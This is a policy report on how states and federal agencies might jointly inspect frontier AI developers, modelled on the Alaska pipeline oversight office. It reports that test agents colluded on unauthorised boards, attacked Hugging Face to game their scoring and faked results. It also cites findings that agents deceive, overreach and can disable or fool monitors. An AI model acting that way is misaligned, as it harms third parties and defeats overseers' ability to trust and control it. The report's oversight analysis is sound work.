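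Most of this research concerns governments that distrust each other. A domestic inspector has an easier job because false statements are punishable by law. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies eventually put their figures in financial disclosures or another channel with real liability, which would give directors a reason to check them. An office could start with electricity meter readings and the scheduling records that cluster operators presumably already keep, then add the newer methods when they work.

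No regulator does this kind of accounting now. The Energy Department's national laboratories come closest, since they run large supercomputers and divide time on them among many users.

### Runs below the threshold

Lawmakers often use a threshold of 10^26 training operations to decide which models deserve attention. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year took fewer operations than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

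In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) wrote that the figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first. Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, noted that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. The company could therefore still fall under a law with this threshold because of one or two large models. But an inspector who looked only at runs above 10^26 would have skipped most of the year's Claude models.

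Lowering the threshold would help, but inspectors would have more sites to cover. A run of 10^25 operations takes 10,000 chips the same 29 days, and far more sites have 10,000 chips than 100,000. The margin of error in the accounts would also matter more, because the 7.6 × 10^25 operations that an auditor might miss in a year could be enough to train a leading model.

In the LessWrong discussion, backslashN was more pessimistic, concluding that many proposed agreements assume small, unmonitored clusters will stay well behind the frontier and that this may already be false. That may be too pessimistic, since Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A company runs many experiments before it settles on the method for a cheap final run, and those experiments need chips too. A company's total computing for research, which is roughly what Dean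 and Larsen want to measure, therefore looks like a better basis for deciding whom to inspect than the size of any one run.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed another measure, pretraining loss, the month before. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and a lower loss generally means a stronger model. Companies would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan was open to shared measures but saw drawbacks in using loss for a limit. One obvious gap is that loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that later teaches a model to write code and solve science problems.

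Judging danger cluster by cluster therefore works poorly, but a cluster is still a good place to check whether a developer's account of its computing is true.

### The model

Specialists test what a model can do by giving it tasks, such as breaking into a practice network or answering questions that would help someone make a chemical weapon. Success is good evidence that the model has the skill, but failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because someone else may get more out of the same model with better instructions or tools.

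The federal government gets some of its tests from private firms. In October 2026 the data company Scale published DualChem, a test to help agencies judge the risk of AI in chemistry. Scale developed it with the Commerce Department's CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), which abbreviates the centre's name as CAISSI.

Inspectors would find it much harder to establish how a model will behave outside a test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, gave little weight to staged demonstrations or to tests that try to measure a model's inclination to misbehave. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish hard tasks or appear to finish them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case of an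 agent taking egregious actions to gain long-term power.

Testers can reach a model over a network, so access to the right version matters more than being at the data centre. If testing happens just before public release, the developer may already have used the model internally for months. California's government wants testing to start earlier, and its recommendations of November 2026 include independent safety tests through all stages of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). During the 29-day run above, a team that needed a week for its tests could examine about four versions.

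### The developer's practices

Every developer has some procedure for deciding when a model is safe to use, who watches its agents and what staff do when something goes wrong, and inspectors could check whether people follow it. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting that require developers to document some of this, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

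California's law leaves companies to design their own safeguards because they hold much of the expertise, and it relies on government bodies to verify their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) recommends that the state strengthen its evaluation system and make sure it learns enough about serious incidents. Otherwise, the state would mostly be reading what companies sent it, as the pipeline's regulators did before 1989.

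METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined part of a risk report by Anthropic, is an example of what real verification involves. The reviewers saw a draft of an internal company review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic's report relied heavily on evidence that the public could not see. METR tried to mark where its own conclusions also relied on such evidence, but readers still have to trust METR on those points.

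METR also examined how companies monitor their agents. It found that the monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that their quality varied and an agent could disable or fool some of them. There is no accepted standard for how good such monitoring must be. Anthropic has proposed measures of how well it oversees its agents, how it divides its computing, and how much of its research AI does. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also announced a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. JPO staff had far less access to Alyeska's maintenance records.

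Inspectors could also get information from employees. Whistleblowers helped expose the pipeline's faults in 1993, and engineers at an AI company may know of problems that don't appear in any log. California's law protects some of them, but Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. A joint office could take confidential statements from staff, but employees the law doesn't protect would take a risk by talking.

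### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a hacking test in which each agent had its own closed environment. About 1,200 of the agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructed what they did between 7 and 13 July. The most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scoring worked in order to trick it.

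An inspector who counted the chips at OpenAI's data centres that week would have found nothing wrong. A register of computing would not have helped much either, since a test with 1,200 agents is an ordinary job and a threshold for training runs would not apply to it. An examination of network security was the only on-site check with a real chance of finding the problem. Specialists who tried to send messages between the closed environments, or out of them, might have found a way before the agents did.

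Tests of the model could have given a general warning. METR's June report had already described agents going too far to complete hard tasks, as the agents in July did. But the main model in the attack was an internal one, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity. A programme that tested models just before release could easily have missed the internal model.

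The developer's own records were probably the best place to look. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, notes that OpenAI has since disclosed that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May. An inspector who read a sample of the agents' messages in June might have noticed the boards a month before the attack, though this is a judgement made in hindsight, and it is unclear how many messages the inspector would have had to read. METR's agreement with OpenAI also excluded how well the company's safeguards worked, so its investigation cannot show whether OpenAI missed a warning.

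Agents also deliberately produced false results in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts. The investigators found these easy to spot and saw no agent succeed in changing the original records. Still, inspectors would need copies of the records that neither the company's staff nor its models can edit.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) did all this in six days on OpenAI's premises, using about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They took no payment from OpenAI. An official team could presumably do similar work, and if it had the legal power to demand records, it would not have to negotiate which questions it could ask.

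METR now wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the break-in.

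### Who has the expertise

CAISI is the obvious federal member of a joint office, but it is in poor shape to lead one. Its director, Chris Fall, left in July 2026 after three months, and the head of its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, took over temporarily (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In November it still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its staff were reporting to the White House, which raised concerns about their independence (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

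Congress may write CAISI into law and authorise funding for it. The House Science Committee advanced a bill to do so in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

| Body | Size | Strongest skills | Main weakness for a joint office |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024; "tiny", according to ABC News | Testing models for dangerous skills | No permanent head; no experience of inspecting sites |
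| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in 2025 | Testing models and their safeguards | No powers in the United States |
| Energy Department's national laboratories | 17 laboratories; roughly 7,000 staff at Oak Ridge alone | Running large computers; classified knowledge of weapons | Few of the staff work on frontier models |
| METR | Three investigators for the July incident | Reading agents' records; reviewing companies' risk reports | Gets access only if the company agrees |
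| State agencies | Varies by state | Air, water, power and, in some states, worker safety | Few people who can test a model |

The British institute has several times CAISI's known budget. It cannot inspect anything in Texas, but it can share methods, and it can test models that a company gives it. In late 2024, the institute and CAISI's predecessor jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

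The national laboratories could fill two gaps. Their computer engineers understand clusters of tens of thousands of chips because they run them, including Oak Ridge's Frontier, which has more than 37,000. Their weapons scientists can judge whether a model's answer about nuclear material is dangerous, which nobody outside government can fully do because the facts are secret. Federal agencies have already pooled some of this knowledge in a task force on AI and national security. The Commerce Department set it up in November 2024 with the Defense Department, ten national laboratories and others, but did not include the states.

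Private evaluators have shown more skill than any agency in examining a developer's practices, at least in public. But they depend on the companies for access and sometimes for income, although METR does not take payment for this kind of assessment. A joint office could hire these evaluators, just as the JPO hired engineering firms, and send them in under its legal powers.

### What the states already know

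State regulators can already do much of the site inspection, because their staff understand air, water and power. Power figures would also help inspectors check a developer's records of its computing. On equipment like Abilene's, a run of 10^26 operations would use about 56 gigawatt-hours, not counting cooling. A state official with no knowledge of AI could ask how that much electricity was used if the developer's register did not account for it.

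For the remaining checks, states would have to hire or borrow people who can read a cluster's job records, attack a network and test a model. California has begun to do this. Michael Chen, who helped write *Trust but Verify*, now works at the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. But another of that report's writers has gone to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI, so the state is competing with the companies for a small group of people. The state relied on four outside experts, three of them professors, for its November recommendations.

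California's other plans would bring in more private expertise. The recommendations build on two recent laws, one on independent verification organisations and one on a state registry of AI auditors. A proposed ballot measure would create a California AI Safety Commission to regulate the largest companies, as the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) described in January.

Borrowing from CAISI or the laboratories would be cheaper for a smaller state, but a state inspector without a security clearance could not see the details of a classified test and might learn only whether the model had passed.

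Texas would start with less state inspection authority than California. It leaves worker safety in private companies to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration, so even the worker safety inspector at Abilene would have to be federal.

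## Federal and state jurisdiction over pipelines and over AI developers

Federal law bars Alaska from setting safety standards for the Trans-Alaska Pipeline. Alaska's strong position comes largely from its land lease and from environmental law, and a state with an AI cluster on private land has no such lease. But Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI developers, so for now such a state is freer than Alaska to write its own safety rules. Most federal proposals from 2026 would take away at least some of that freedom.

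### The pipeline rule

Under federal pipeline safety law, a state "may not adopt or continue in force safety standards for interstate pipeline facilities", a displacement of state law known as preemption. The only exception is for state programmes that require people to call before they dig near a pipe. A state can regulate intrastate pipelines itself if it certifies its safety programme to the Transportation Department every year, and its standards may be stricter than the federal ones if the two are compatible.

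The Trans-Alaska Pipeline counts as interstate even though it never leaves Alaska, because most of its oil continues by tanker to other states.

The rule covers only safety standards. The same law does not let the Transportation Department choose a pipeline's location or route, and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 lets states add their own requirements on oil spills. Alaska can therefore approve spill plans, issue air permits and enforce its lease, but it cannot regulate how thick the pipe must be.

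Federal law can limit the conditions a government sets as a landlord. A fuel pipeline ran under Seattle's streets with the city's permission. After another part of the same company's system exploded in Bellingham in 1999, killing three people, Seattle made extra safety measures a condition of letting the pipeline stay. In *Olympic Pipe Line v. Seattle* (2006), the federal appeals court whose territory includes Alaska held that the city was regulating safety, which federal law did not allow, rather than acting as an ordinary property owner.

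Alaska's lease is probably less vulnerable to a preemption challenge, because the owners accepted its terms in 1974, five years before Congress applied the preemption rule to oil pipelines, and accepted them again at the 2002 renewal. Still, a state that copied Alaska by writing safety terms into a land deal could not be sure a court would uphold them.

Even without a lease, a certified state may inspect interstate pipelines on the Transportation Department's behalf if the department signs an agreement allowing it. Washington State has inspected interstate lines under such an agreement. The federal government still sets and enforces the standards, while the state contributes inspectors and local knowledge. For a cluster like Abilene, this is a closer precedent than Alaska's lease because such an agreement can be used on private land.

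### What states control at the site

States and their local governments decide whether a developer may build a data centre on a given site. They also issue most of its air and water permits, and state utility commissions oversee many of the terms on which it buys electricity. These are the politically safest powers states have over AI.

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for a federal law to override state AI laws that conflicted with national policy. But it told the officials drafting the proposal to leave out several subjects, including data centre infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), child safety, and the states' own purchases of AI.

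A joint office that covered only buildings, power and pollution would therefore face little risk of preemption, but it would miss nearly everything that distinguishes a training cluster from other buildings that use a lot of electricity.

### The frontier developer laws of three states

California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois' SB 315 regulate AI developers rather than data centers. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws' definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical.

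All three laws require large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The details below come from the laws, from MultiState and from Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compared the laws with a federal draft in June.

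| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | Mid-2026 |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 training operations | Same | Same |
| Annual revenue of a "large" developer | Over $500 million | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Filing of ownership details with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
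| Independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty for one violation | $1 million | $3 million, for a repeat | $3 million, for a repeat |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The Illinois audits begin in 2028, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*. Engine, which speaks for start-ups, notes that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill after opposing similar efforts. OpenAI called the approach "reverse federalism", in which rules set by a few large states become the national standard.

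In his report for AEI, John Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a fair argument for a first law, but these laws only let states read documents and sue companies. None of them provides for officials to enter a data centre or examine a training run in progress.

The three states would therefore contribute incident reports and lawyers to a joint office, whereas their counterparts in the pipeline office contributed a lease, a right of entry and the power to stop the flow of oil.

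### The president's order and the June draft

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December the president tried to discourage such laws without Congress by issuing Executive Order 14365, which relied on pressure, including lawsuits against states and the threat of withholding some federal money. The order could not override state laws, because only Congress, or an agency acting under a law Congress has passed, can do that.

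GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* credits the order with getting Colorado, Utah and Texas to repeal or narrow legislation, but the order did not stop California, New York or Illinois. Six months after it was issued, states were increasingly passing AI laws, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have turned much of the three states' approach into federal law. It would also have barred states for three years from establishing, continuing or enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model. The wording of this ban is close to that of the pipeline rule, which has no end date.

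States would have kept their general laws and their rules on how people use AI after its release. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that rules on use are hard to separate from rules on development. If a state law on chatbots required a company to change how it trained its model, a court would have to decide whether the law regulated development or use.

A state law on inspecting training runs would be an easier case because it would, almost by definition, regulate AI development. The draft would have blocked that law but still let the state require an ordinary air permit for the building where the training takes place.

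The sponsors replied to the states that the draft "federalized" their laws and kept state attorneys general as enforcers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because its preemption was so broad.

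### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the frontier AI part of the draft. On 23 July they introduced it as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes three levels of duty:

- Every frontier developer, meaning one that has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, must publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents.
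- A large developer must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and undergo an independent audit every year. It qualifies as large if it has revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years.
- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, must also retain an independent verification organisation (IVO).

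An IVO is a federally licensed private auditor. It would continuously assess whether the developer was controlling catastrophic risk well enough, and it could see unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

The developer would be the IVO's client, which is a weakness. The sponsors seem to have recognised this, since the bill calls for a yearly GAO report on whether IVOs are independent of the industry.

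The Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days and would need a written finding that the catastrophic risk was imminent. Each renewal would need a new finding. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court in Washington. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

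This is the closest provision in any of the bills to the pipeline's stop order, but its threshold is much higher. The official in charge of the Alaska agreement can also halt work over a breach of a safety term. Under the FRONTIER Act, breaking a safety commitment would lead to a fine unless it also created an imminent catastrophic risk.

Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general who opted in would receive incident reports and the redacted audits, and could sue to enforce the federal rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. States would have no part in the inspections. This is almost the reverse of the arrangement for interstate pipelines, where a state can inspect for the federal government but cannot take over its enforcement.

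The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: transparency, independent auditing or verification, and incident reporting. According to the summary, the clause is aimed at statutes like those of California, New York and Illinois, so the sponsors evidently want to displace existing laws too, despite the word "new".

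The clause might also block a state from sending its own inspectors. It does not mention inspection, and a visit by state officials is not third-party auditing, but a developer would probably argue in court that the visit amounted to verification. Congress could prevent that lawsuit by adding one sentence stating whether states may inspect.

The bill would let a new Commerce Department official raise the reporting threshold, but the summary mentions no power to lower it. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 already fall below it, according to Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. If training keeps getting cheaper, more of the important models will fall outside the federal reporting rules, and states might be unable to impose their own.

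The narrower preemption won over some opponents. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the FRONTIER Act, according to Capitol Releases. Trahan announced further revisions on 19 November, so some of these details may change.

### The Senate talks and the SAFE AI outline

Senators John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, are working on an AI bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, cites a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. In September, no text was public and the negotiators still disagreed about who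 should run the safety tests.

Anthropic has also been circulating a draft bill, which would override some state laws and let the government block a model only after proving an imminent catastrophic risk to a court. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company promised to rewrite part of the bill after safety advocates objected.

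The main opposing proposal is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of it on 19 November. It includes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers, as the FRONTIER Act does, but unlike that bill it would let states adopt stronger rules.

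None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to remain different from one another after the election but thinks the election could lead to a federal standard.

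### One national rule or a federal floor

Supporters of a single national rule want to give developers what Obernolte calls "clear rules of the road" without undermining American innovation. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors also want to avoid a patchwork of state regulations.

The strongest argument against state regulation of AI developers is that the strictest large state could end up setting the rules for the whole country, although people elsewhere never voted for its legislators. A company trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so it cannot easily train a stricter version for California and a looser one for Texas.

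One reply is that the patchwork hardly exists for frontier developers. The three laws are so similar that KPMG (2026) thinks they could become a national standard in practice. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours, and within 24 when lives are in danger, meets the deadlines of all three states. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) also questions the White House's use of the patchwork argument.

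That reply is convincing about today's laws, which mostly require paperwork. It may become less so, because Illinois has already added audits and other states have bills. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists Michigan and Massachusetts among them. Inspections would also be a heavier burden than reports. Five states might each request the same computing logs in a different format and send separate teams to inspect the same controls.

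Supporters of a federal floor want a national minimum that states can exceed. Jacobs describes the SAFE AI proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy says it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office. The record so far supports leaving room for states, since three states have enacted frontier safety laws and Congress has enacted none.

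A federal floor would leave the patchwork of state rules in place, because a developer would have to meet both the federal rule and each stricter state rule.

Some people would accept a national rule within limits. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants preemption to cover only a narrow federal function and to leave state lawsuits alone. It also says that complying with the federal rules should not protect a company from liability under other laws. Some supporters of the FRONTIER Act want state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements are ready, according to Capitol Releases. The bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and agencies often miss such deadlines. If preemption began on the day of signing, developers might spend half a year or more under neither set of rules.

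Pipeline law compromises by letting states exceed the federal minimum only for intrastate lines. That compromise does not transfer well to AI, because hardly any frontier model would count as intrastate. For a joint office, the choice between a federal minimum and a single national standard may also matter less than it seems. State officials could still inspect under a single standard, as they do for interstate pipelines. If a federal minimum came without any inspection power, each state would have to create that power itself.

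### A training run in two states

Suppose a company based in San Francisco trains one model on 60,000 chips in Texas and 40,000 in New Mexico. The run takes 1.5 × 10^26 operations, or about 43 days at the speeds used earlier for the cluster of 100,000 chips. (The case is invented, but OpenAI does have Stargate sites in both states.)

| Who | What officials could check today | What they could not |
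|---|---|---|
| Texas | Air and water permits and power supply at its own site | The training run; the New Mexico site |
| New Mexico | The same at its own site, plus worker safety | The training run; the Texas site |
| California | The published framework, incident reports, and company records under a subpoena | Either site |
| Federal agencies | Pollution at both sites, worker safety in Texas, and the model if the company agreed to testing | The training run, without the company's consent or a separate legal basis |

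New York might also have a claim, because its law covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. Offering the finished model to New Yorkers would probably be enough. The Constitution limits how far a state can reach beyond its borders, but not as strictly as companies might hope. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

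California can therefore regulate what the company discloses about a run in Texas, but it needs the company's permission or Texas's help to send an inspector there.

Dividing the run also makes it harder to notice. The Texas chips do 9 × 10^25 operations and the New Mexico chips do 6 × 10^25. If each state counted only the operations done within its borders, neither would find a run above the usual threshold. California's law avoids this problem by counting the whole run.

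Electricity use could connect the parts of the run. At Abilene's rate of about 0.8 kilowatts per chip, the computing equipment would draw 48 megawatts in Texas and 32 in New Mexico, or about 50 and 33 gigawatt-hours over the 43 days. Either figure alone could come from an ordinary data centre. An official with both figures and the company's record of the run from California could check whether they were consistent.

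Nobody has all three at present. An information-sharing agreement like the Joint Pipeline Office's would help a good deal, provided each state first had the legal right to collect its part and pass it on.

A stop order would be harder to arrange. If Texas shut down its site halfway through the run because of a gas turbine fault, the company could load the latest saved copy of the weights in New Mexico and continue there. The remaining 22 days of work would take about 54 on the smaller cluster, assuming the job fitted on it. Only an order to the company itself could reliably halt the training, and no state has a specific power to issue one. The FRONTIER Act would give that power to the Secretary of Commerce, wherever the chips were.

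### The California suit and the federal investigation

Federal and state officials are already acting against the same developer without a joint office. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Pho reported that SB 53 did not cover the break-in, so the state presumably had to rely on more general law.

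The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had started earlier. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation that began in the summer. It wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that the commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The commission is relying on its existing power over unfair and deceptive business practices.

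An advantage of separate enforcement was that neither government needed the other's permission. California did not have to wait for the FTC to finish, and a settlement between OpenAI and the FTC would not necessarily end California's case. The Joint Pipeline Office's agreements preserve this freedom for each member.

Two teams of lawyers may spend months collecting many of the same records about what OpenAI's agents did and what the company knew, and may still reach different conclusions. The FTC can share some records without a joint office, since federal law lets it give investigative files to a state that promises to keep them confidential and use them only for law enforcement.

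Both governments started with their existing general powers and were responding to events that had already happened. The FRONTIER Act would probably leave room for another case like California's, because it preserves generally applicable state laws. It would restrict the FTC more, because only the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model on the ground that a catastrophe was imminent. The FTC could presumably still pursue a company that had misled its customers about safety.

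## Funding, public reporting and the office's decline after 2004

Alyeska has repaid most of the Joint Pipeline Office's reported costs, yet the office shrank after 2004 and stopped publishing reports. Lack of money does not seem to have been the main reason. An AI inspectorate could likewise charge developers for its costs, but it would need other protection against the same decline.

### Who paid for the office

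Under the federal right-of-way agreement, Alyeska must reimburse the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) for its reasonable oversight costs, an arrangement known as cost recovery.

The state's position was weaker at first because it depended on a separate agreement, made in September 1990, in which Alyeska agreed to pay part of what the Department of Natural Resources spent on monitoring the pipeline. GAO reported in 1995 that the company's share for that year was up to $800,000 of an expected $1 million. Alaska let the department spend up to $1.7 million on the JPO, but only if it could raise the money through such agreements. The department expected to raise only about $1.3 million, including $335,000 in rents and $100,000 from gravel sales.

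The other agencies paid their JPO staff from their own yearly budgets, and the JPO left those costs out of its figures. In April 1995, three of these agencies supplied 28 of the JPO's 84 positions, so the joint work cost noticeably more than the published totals.

Those totals rose from about $3.5 million in 1993 to just over $5 million in 1995. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General reported lower totals of $2.7 million for 1997 and $3.3 million for 1998. They most likely fell because the rush to correct the faults found in 1993 was ending, though the two sets of auditors may also have counted differently.

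Between February 1994 and March 1995, Alyeska separately paid $9.2 million for the JPO's consultants and related contracts, more per month than the office itself cost. The office and these contracts together cost about $13 million a year, or roughly two cents for each barrel the pipeline carried.

### Two worries about the operator's money

There is little sign that relying on Alyeska's money made the JPO lenient towards the company. BLM used that money to hire the auditors who called Alyeska's quality programme dysfunctional. Alyeska could not withhold payment from BLM over a finding it disliked, although it could argue that a cost was unreasonable. The state was more exposed to pressure from Alyeska because the company had negotiated how much it would pay the state.

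Funding could also shrink with the operator's business. GAO warned in 1995 that falling oil flow would pressure Alyeska to cut costs, and that government staffing cuts might strain the JPO at the same time. In 2024 the pipeline carried less than a quarter of the oil it had carried in 1988.

The work of overseeing a pipeline does not fall as fast as the flow of oil. Oil that moves slowly gets colder, so water separates from it and collects at the bottom of the pipe, and more wax sticks to the walls. Both can increase corrosion. Thawing permafrost also makes some of the pipeline's supports sink. Inspectors in 2026 therefore have to check for problems that were smaller or absent when the pipeline was full.

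Cost recovery should withstand a drop in oil flow, because Alyeska owes BLM's reasonable costs however much oil it moves. When GAO examined the office's decline in 2025, officials and others attributed it to fewer projects and changes in federal roles. GAO had correctly warned in 1995 that the office would shrink, but it was probably wrong about the cause.

### What outsiders could see

From 1995 the JPO ran a Comprehensive Monitoring Program with three stages. Staff first made individual checks in the field or on paper. Specialists then combined related checks into assessments, which were the main way of telling Alyeska what to correct. Finally, the office published reports, each normally covering about 18 months, with its findings and the company's replies. For a 1998 report, for example, the JPO picked eight of the previous year's projects, inspected them and reviewed their paperwork.

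The JPO issued 12 of these reports by 2004 and six more by 2007. They were not always reliable, and the Office of Inspector General told the JPO to set up an internal review to make sure they were accurate and supported by evidence. But the reports let the public see what the regulators thought of one named company, and auditors could check them.

After the congressional hearings of the early 1990s, the JPO also opened a toll-free hotline so that workers could take concerns about safety, the environment and the condition of the pipeline directly to regulators. Some workers had good reason to avoid their managers. In a June 1994 survey of 200 contract employees, some said they feared losing their jobs if they identified problems. On at least three occasions that summer, supervisors or managers at Alyeska tried to hide problems or punish the people who reported them, although senior management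 stepped in each time it found out.

In July 1999 a private group made 44 allegations against Alyeska and the JPO, including electrical violations and improper certificates for inspectors. The Office of Inspector General concluded that each was unsupported, already known or already being dealt with. It relied largely on material from the two accused bodies, namely a table prepared by the JPO and a report by Alyeska's consultant.

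### The citizens' council

The most durable outside check has been the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council, which represents communities and groups harmed by the Exxon Valdez spill. It monitors the Valdez terminal and the tankers with funding from Alyeska, which does not run the council.

Alyeska and the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council signed a contract in February 1990 that guarantees the council yearly funding, access to Alyeska's facilities and independence from the company. The funding started at $2 million a year and later passed $4 million, according to the council's *Contract between the Council and Alyeska*. The contract lasts as long as oil flows through the pipeline, according to *About the Council*. The weakest part of the arrangement is that the two sides renegotiate the amount every three years, because a company that resented the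 council's criticism could bargain hard.

Congress recognized the council in federal law later in 1990. The council can only advise, and it can sue only to enforce its contracts, according to PolicyRisk's *Terminal and tanker oversight and monitoring*.

The council has influence because it is persistent. After the vapour leaks at the Valdez tanks in 2022, it commissioned a safety report, which found, among other things, that oversight of the terminal had declined. In April 2023 it wrote to Congress that the JPO no longer coordinated oversight effectively. Alaska's two senators then asked GAO to investigate. GAO had last reviewed the JPO in 1995 and might have waited longer to do so again without the council.

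### How the joint work wound down

| Year | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2005 | The JPO published its last joint annual report; BLM and the state department later wrote their own |
| 2007 | The last monitoring report came out |
| 2009 | The last newsletter came out |
| 2010 | BLM moved out of the shared premises |
| 2011 | Staff updated the website for the last time before it closed |
| 2018 | BLM cut its pipeline engineering posts and reduced its Valdez staff from three people to one |

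Some of the decline was largely unplanned. According to former JPO officials, most of the state agencies moved into a shared state building because of a decision made higher up in the state government. The agencies published their last public report in 2007, but the operating agreement they signed in 2008 still promised such reports.

The largest cause seems to have been a change in the pipeline. In 2001 Alyeska began replacing diesel-fuelled pumps with electric ones and moving control of the line to a single centre. The JPO reviewed this work in detail until it ended in 2015. After that there was less construction to review, and state officials said engineers could now spot pump station problems from Anchorage and make fewer field inspections. That saves travel but means relying more on the operator's instruments.

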